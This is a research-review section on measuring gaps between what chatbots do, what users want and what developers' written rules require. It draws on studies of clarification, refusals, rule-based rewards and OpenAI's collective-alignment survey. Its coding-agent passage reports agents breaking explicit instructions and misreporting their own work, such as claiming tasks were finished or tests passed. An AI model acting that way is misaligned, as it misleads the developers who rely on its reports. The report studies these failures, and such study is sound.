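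This is one scenario, and the difference will often be smaller. But it supports the earlier suggestion that raters should tick every kind of reply that would have been fine. Asking for a favourite is also useful, since a developer choosing between two acceptable behaviours would want to know if one is far more popular.

In 63 of the 4,000 sets of answers, the person's first choice was something they had also marked as inappropriate. The researchers left these out of their main comparison with models. Many may have been mistakes, but others could be honest, since a person can want a robot to do something they don't think it ought to do. Excluding these answers makes the data more consistent, but it removes the cases that most clearly show the difference between what people want and what they think is appropriate.

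### Which findings recur

The studies differ in who supplied each label and in what they meant by "wanted".

| Study | Who said what was wanted | Who said what the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Lubrano and colleagues | The person in the conversation, by preference | The same person |
| Oh and colleagues | Six native speakers, by expected language | Language-identification software |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Ten raters per scenario, by preferable action | Gemini 3 Flash |
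| Cheng and colleagues | People in a user study, by expectation | Nobody in the comparison of expectations; models stated what they assumed users wanted |
| *InterSocialBench* | At least 11 people per scenario, by first choice and by what was appropriate | Models picked a behaviour themselves |
| Noshin and colleagues | Nobody | GPT-5.5 for chatbots' replies |

Averaging mismatch rates across these designs would be a mistake. A wrong language, unwelcome advice and an unwanted follow-up question are different kinds of failure, and the people asked what they wanted ranged from the users themselves to strangers reading a prompt.

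Mismatches between actual and wanted replies often lean in one direction. Models chose the non-English language too often, and it was far more common for Sparrow to search too little than too much. In the advice study, models tended to encourage people to express their feelings when raters preferred composure. One-sided mismatches help developers because they suggest a specific change.

People also often disagree about what is wanted when they read the same conversation, as they did for the emotional conversations and many of the advice scenarios. This did not happen with the Korean and English prompts, but only because the researchers had removed most of the unclear cases. Models, by contrast, tend to give similar replies. The advice study found this for recommendations, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found it for default replies more generally.

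Three other findings each rest on a single study. The evidence that models predict observed labels better than preferred ones comes only from the eleven participants in the emotional conversations. The other two findings are the difference between what people expect from an AI and from a person, and the contrast between acceptable and favourite behaviour. The near-perfect results when users state the language they want may not extend to vaguer wishes, such as wanting sympathy without advice.

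Newer models have since replaced the leading models tested in the studies of language, advice and emotional support, so the percentages for particular models are mainly of historical interest. In AttuneBench, people labelled conversations with even older chatbots, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. A current model might produce fewer or different mismatches.

Results about people should last longer, but not indefinitely. In the 28-day trial described earlier, people who discussed personal issues with ChatGPT became more willing to take such issues to an AI. If they also come to expect more sympathy from it, the difference between what people expect from an AI and from each other could shrink even if the models don't change.

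## What a mismatch says about the model, its written rules and its raters

Suppose raters keep recording that a chatbot named an actress when they wanted it to ask which film they meant. Retraining the chatbot may be the wrong response. It may be following a rule its developer wrote, and then retraining would make it break the rule. Or the raters may be evenly split over whether they want questions, and retraining would only change which of them are disappointed.

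### Comparing both labels with the written rules

A third label, the required label, helps to tell these situations apart. It is the behaviour category that the written specification calls for in that conversation. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as both an internal guide to intended behaviour and a public document that outsiders can criticise. Whoever assigns the required label should see the user's request but not the chatbot's reply or the rater's wishes, since either could affect how they read the specification.

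Take the earlier invented example of 100 replies to questions like the one about Annie, with a mismatch rate of 30%. Suppose the specification tells the chatbot to ask a question unless one meaning is much likelier than the others. The required labels might divide the replies like this:

| Which labels agree | Replies | Counted as a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | No |
| Preferred and required, but not observed | 19 | Yes |
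| Observed and required, but not preferred | 11 | Yes |
| Observed and preferred, but not required | 20 | No |

The chatbot broke the rule in 39 replies, but raters were happy with 20 of them, so the mismatch rate misses about half of the violations.

The 19 replies that the raters judged wrong and that also broke the rule are the simplest to deal with. The chatbot didn't ask when it should have, or asked when it should have answered, so the developer needs to change the chatbot.

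In the next 11, the chatbot followed its written rules and the raters disliked the result. In a more serious example, a user asks for a political message aimed at one voter, and the chatbot refuses, as the rule requires. The developer has to review the rule rather than retrain the chatbot, then either change the rule or keep it and have the chatbot explain its refusals better.

The 20 replies where the chatbot broke the rule and raters wanted it to are easy to overlook because nobody complains. What the developer should do about them depends on the rule's purpose. If a user wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel, and the chatbot says so despite a rule against flattery, the developer should probably retrain it and accept more mismatches. If users are content with "Aileen Quinn" and it was the answer they needed, the rule may be too fussy.

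With more than two categories, all three labels can differ. For example, someone asks how much of a medicine to take and wants a single figure, the rule requires the usual range and a suggestion to check with a pharmacist, and the chatbot refuses. The refusal matches neither what the person wanted nor what the rule requires, so the developer can start by training the model not to refuse such questions. The developer should separately decide whether the rule should require a range or a single figure before anyone writes the new training examples.

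A developer can sometimes work out the size of each group without having all three labels for the same replies. Let m be the mismatch rate, v the share of replies that break the rule, and d the share of conversations where raters and the rule disagree. With two categories, any reply whose labels aren't all the same has exactly one odd label, so

share where only the chatbot is out of step = (m + v − d) / 2

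In the example, that is (30 + 39 − 31) / 2, or 19%. Separate teams could measure the three rates on different random samples of the same traffic. With more categories, the formula overstates the answer by half the share of replies where all three labels differ.

### When the chatbot breaks a rule that raters support

Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's specification, with lower scores for avoiding political manipulation and handling regulated advice, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% against Anthropic's. Both models are now old, but a developer still has to ask of any model whether it failed to recognise the right behaviour or recognised it and did something else.

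One way to find out is to test the model twice on the same conversations. First, the model replies as usual. Then, in a fresh session, the developer shows it the conversation and asks which kind of reply would be best, or which of two finished replies is better. A model that chooses badly probably needs clearer rules or better examples. If it chooses well but replies badly, it has the necessary knowledge, and the developer should look at what its training rewarded. A third run, with the wanted behaviour stated in the prompt, checks whether the model can produce it at all. The models in the Korean and English study could, once someone told them which language to use.

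Su and Cardie ran the first two parts of this test. When they asked their ten models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But as described earlier, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. If one of those models recognised 60% of the ambiguous questions and asked only about those, it would still have answered 11 out of every 12 questions it recognised as ambiguous without asking for clarification.

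The models were less able to recognise ambiguity than this suggests, though. They did worse on clear questions, and several called more than half of them ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones without being able to tell them from clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, getting about 90% of the clear questions right but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. A developer therefore needs to include clear questions in the test.

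Models also recognized some kinds of ambiguity better than others. When they explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to different versions of something, as in the Annie example, more often than people did. They were much less likely than people to notice unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. Someone who tested a model only on questions about films might wrongly expect it to ask for clarification when needed on questions about history.

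Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often and didn't help them spot ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. If a developer adds a search tool to a chatbot, the chatbot could fail to ask when it should more often, even though the model hasn't changed.

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find useful but not admissions of uncertainty. That is plausible, but they tested finished models and didn't vary the training. The models may also have missed the ambiguity when they were just answering, and looked for it only when asked "Is this question ambiguous?"

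An older study, *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap in judgements of quality. It introduced PROFILE, a method for working out which qualities matter most to people and to models. PROFILE scores each quality, such as length, in much the same way as the strength measure in *Feedback Forensics*. It takes the share of pairs in which the preferred reply has more of the quality and subtracts the share in which it has less. The researchers ranked the qualities by score and compared the resulting lists of priorities for people and models.

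They did this for eight models in two settings, judging and writing. For judging, the models chose between existing replies. For writing, the models produced five versions of a reply, meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5, and a higher-scoring version counted as preferred over a lower-scoring one. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o's priorities had a correlation of 0.822 with people's when it was judging but only 0.156 when it was writing. It therefore put about 91% of pairs of qualities in the same order as people did when it was judging, and about 58% when it was writing.

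Length explains much of the difference. GPT-4o's higher-scoring summaries were almost always longer (a score of 0.978), whereas people cared most about whether a summary kept the intent and formality of the original. The writing test may exaggerate this difference, because a model told to write a summary that deserves 1 out of 5 may just write a very short one. That would show how it imitates bad work, not necessarily what it normally aims for. According to Oh, Kim and colleagues, the 5-point versions closely resembled the models' ordinary replies. This suggests that the 5-point versions reflect what the models normally aim for, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about the 1-point versions.

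Their attempt to use the gap is more convincing. A model wrote two summaries of a post, GPT-4o picked the better one and gave reasons, and the first model then wrote an improved version. With this feedback, the changes GPT-4o made to its own summaries correlated at 0.45 with people's priorities. When it revised without feedback, the correlation was −0.07 or −0.29, depending on the procedure. Two other models also improved with GPT-4o's feedback. The test used only 100 posts and models from 2024, but it suggests that when a model can recognise a good reply, developers can use its judgement to improve what it writes.

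### Symptoms and causes in coding sessions

When a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands, doesn't do what a developer wanted, the developer often says right away what that was. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 labelled each episode's symptom (what went wrong) separately from its cause, and episodes could have several labels.

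The agent most often broke an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of episodes. One agent turned a small change to a single database column into a full migration. In 27% of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for instance by saying something was finished when it wasn't.

These symptoms need different remedies because they tend to have different causes. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request. One developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. Clarifying questions would help in such cases, but they would do little for broken instructions, since the developer had already said what to do. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of the broken instructions to a failure to follow instructions, and about 5% to the agent's default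 habits overriding the developer's preference, such as refusing to use a newly released model it didn't recognize.

However, "Failed to follow instructions" barely explains why an agent broke an instruction. The agent could have forgotten the instruction in a long session, misunderstood it or prioritized finishing the task. Causes were also harder to label than symptoms. Two researchers agreed on 79% of the symptoms in a sample but only 65% of the causes, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels for 84% of the symptoms and 72% of the causes. To find a cause, a developer would do better to rerun the task with one thing changed. If repeating the instruction near the end of the session fixes the problem, the agent had probably lost track of it.

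The researchers also had to discard nearly half of the 29,896 episodes that GPT-5.4 first extracted. One recurring error was flagging behaviour as inappropriate when the developer hadn't objected to it. In effect, the model's label replaced the developer's, which is a risk for anyone who uses a model to infer what users wanted.

### Training towards the required behaviour

Once a developer knows that a model is breaking a good rule, they can reward it for following that rule. In 2024, OpenAI researchers developed an early method for this, called rule-based rewards. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this work distinguished types of refusal, such as soft and hard, and set rules for when each is appropriate.

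The policy assigned each request a type of response. A request for help with a crime might call for a hard refusal, which is brief and doesn't lecture. A message about self-harm might call for a soft refusal that acknowledges the person's feelings. A harmless request called for a normal answer. Each type came with a list of features that a reply should or shouldn't have, and a language model estimated the probability that a reply had each one. The training reward was then

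total reward = preference score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is the estimated probability of a feature and each w is a weight, which is negative for unwanted features. In an invented case, a judgemental refusal has a preference score of 1.0 and a plain one has 0.8. Both clearly decline (0.95, with a weight of 1), but the first probably contains judgemental language (0.9, with a weight of −1) and the second probably doesn't (0.05). The totals are 1.05 and 1.70, so training favours the plain refusal although the reward model preferred the other.

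Like Sparrow's training, this method combines a score for what people like with a score for following rules. It suits the 19 replies in the earlier table that break a rule raters support. If raters reject the rule, the method would make the chatbot more consistently give replies they don't want.

### When raters reject the rule

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, with what people want. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. Three of the replies came from a model told to represent different views of the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the other. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, which the participants hadn't read, and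 OpenAI compared the model's rankings with the participants'.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure comes from comparing pairs of replies, random guessing would agree 50% of the time. People mostly agreed with the model on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

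The 80% may be too high as a measure of support for the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Where a rule was vague, the model may have favored the kind of reply people tend to like. Having policy staff rank a sample of the replies would have helped show how large this effect was.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that people would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't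 show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have approved.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content. The old wording allowed "general" persuasive content that didn't exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new wording allows content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, whatever the politician, party or topic. OpenAI counted a change as a clarification if the existing principles already permitted what people wanted but the text could be read another way. In such cases, the rule's intent matched what raters wanted, but its poor wording made the required label wrong.

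OpenAI turned down a more significant request from many participants, who wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. It refused because of the risk of individual political targeting on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which many participants supported. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions. The erotica case is unusual because OpenAI already intended to allow it, as these participants wished, but wanted more research and better safeguards first.

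OpenAI had a reasonable argument on political targeting. A participant who judges one tailored message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them, and the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits using OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. But a developer could defend almost any unpopular rule by saying it prevents harms that raters can't see. To check, the developer could explain the reason for the rule to the people who rejected it and ask them again. If most then accept it, they lacked information when they first answered. If they still object, the developer is overruling them on a question of values and should say so.

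People agreed with the Spec 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% for following it. Even if both figures described the same replies, they would only set limits on the mismatch rate, as separate totals for behaviour and wishes do. If a model breaks the rules in 21% of replies and people disagree with the rules in 20%, the mismatch rate could be anywhere from 1% to 41%, depending on how often both happen in the same reply.

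### When raters want different things

People often want different things from an AI model, though this report has so far mostly treated "what raters wanted" as one thing per conversation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for an ideal AI model, from PRISM's opening survey. Truthfulness was the most popular value, requested by 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Some features, such as safety guardrails and human-like behaviour, had both supporters and opponents.

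People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the model to voice unpopular views. If a form offered "told the truth" as a preferred label, nearly everyone would tick it, and the developer would learn nothing about these differences. Narrower categories would reveal them. *PRISM-X* (2026) has separate clusters of people's wishes for not lying, being factually correct, citing good sources, presenting several viewpoints and admitting uncertainty.

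The answers behind the 49% averaged only 40 words, so they record what came to mind first and don't show that half of people are indifferent to the truth. Two researchers coding the same answers also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far when they suggest that if well-funded models still make up facts, developers have failed to identify what people want. Developers may know that users want accurate answers and still be unable to build a model that always gives them. In that case the cause is the model, and asking users again wouldn't help.

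Raters often disagree about particular replies too. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of replies, and found clear disagreement over which was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They read samples of these disagreements and concluded that differences over length played a part in about 40% and unclear requests in about 20%. Errors in the replies played a part in only 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers inferred these reasons without asking the raters, and their agreement with each other was moderate. But if they are roughly right, most disagreement comes from people wanting different things rather than from carelessness.

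Standard reward models hide disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the raters' combined scores for each reply, on a scale from 1 to 5. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two replies when raters had agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points when raters had strongly preferred opposite replies. A chatbot trained on it would learn to strongly favor the replies that one group preferred. In their tests, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply was better at telling disagreement from agreement.

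Taking the majority's preferred label has the same defect. Suppose that for a question about universal basic income, 45% of people want a clear verdict, 40% want arguments on both sides and 15% want only the results of trials. Even the most popular default would not be the first choice of 55%. Reporting "gave a verdict" as what raters wanted would hide this, as would reporting a single preferred label for the advice scenarios where raters were almost evenly divided.

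A compromise can sometimes satisfy most people even when it isn't the most popular first choice. If two thirds of the people who wanted a verdict would also be happy with arguments on both sides, the balanced reply would satisfy 70% of people. This is another reason to let raters tick every reply they find acceptable.

OpenAI's later project *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected wishes of this more detailed kind. Participants in the 2025 survey rated criteria for a good reply to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset covers 986 prompts, with about 15 criteria for each. Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context.

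The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant views in the group. Even the full version loses some disagreement when they turn it into a score. Each criterion that a reply meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If half of the raters give a criterion 10 and half give it −10, the average is zero, the same as for a criterion nobody cares about. The score doesn't show such splits, but anyone can look for them in the individual ratings, which are in the dataset.

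To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores agreed with the combined order on about 75% of comparisons. The full and short versions did almost equally well. This is weak evidence that leaving out the conflicting criteria does no harm, because all the new replies were based on the one that the crowd had originally ranked highest. People whom the crowd had outvoted may have had no reply they liked.

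CoVal is more useful for showing differences within a single behaviour category. Two GPT-5 models refused to help someone use forged documents and bribes to adopt a child from Guatemala. Both would receive the observed label "refused", but only one clearly explained the legal penalties and pointed the user towards experts in Guatemalan adoption law, as participants had wanted. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, 20% of the disagreements they examined involved two different refusals, and only 5% were about whether to refuse.

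*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which describes the Community Alignment project, shows that models can share a default that is far from what many people want. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies to everyday requests. The replies expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. For example, someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss might want spiritual comfort or find it unwelcome. People's choices varied widely within every country, but almost all of the 21 models leaned towards secular and individualist values when replying in English. Only 41% of people's average scores fell within the region that the models covered.

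The 59% figure compares averages over many prompts, so it doesn't mean that models disappointed 59% of people. Someone who leans traditional overall may still like a secular answer about travel. The main analysis also left out every case where a person chose an ordinary reply from a Llama model over the three that the researchers had prepared, which excluded some people who were content with a default. The evidence that models rarely offer the alternatives is stronger. When the researchers took four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four replies representing diverse values raised this to 60%.

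How a developer should respond to a split among raters depends on its cause. If people want questions for medical topics and direct answers for films, a more specific rule can satisfy everyone. If some people always want questions and others never do, the chatbot needs a setting or has to learn what each user likes. If the same people answer differently when asked again, some of the split may be noise from wishes they formed on the spot. The project's dataset of 233,319 comparisons could help separate these causes. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its sets of replies, and many people judged several conversations, so researchers can check whether a disagreement depends on the person or the topic.

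### What a low mismatch rate can miss

After a developer has fixed the model, revised the rules and allowed for differences between users, raters may find very few mismatches. This result is reassuring only about conversations like those in the sample. If raters find no mismatches in 1,000 randomly chosen replies, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 30,000 unwanted replies in every 10 million.

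Rare situations are a bigger problem. If one conversation in 10,000 involves one kind of dangerous request, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.9999^1000). The chatbot could mishandle every such request without affecting the result. Developers can search for these conversations or write them deliberately, but they should report the results separately, because a sample chosen for difficulty can't be used to estimate how often difficulties occur.

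The results also depend on which people and prompts are sampled. OpenAI's survey included only people who could read English, and it used prompts that OpenAI had chosen. A chatbot that satisfied everyone surveyed might still do badly in Hindi or on subjects the prompts didn't cover. Users who gave up on the chatbot after a bad experience won't be in a later sample of its conversations.

Some harms are invisible even to a careful rater who reads the right conversation. The damage from tailored political messages appears only at scale, and other harms fall on someone outside the conversation or come months later.

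In other cases, the rater lacks the information. Tang and colleagues could count an agent's false report about its work only when the developer noticed it and complained in the chat, so their count leaves out developers who quietly fixed the code themselves or who believed the report. A rater who wanted working code, and who wrongly believes the agent's statement that all the tests passed, will record a match.
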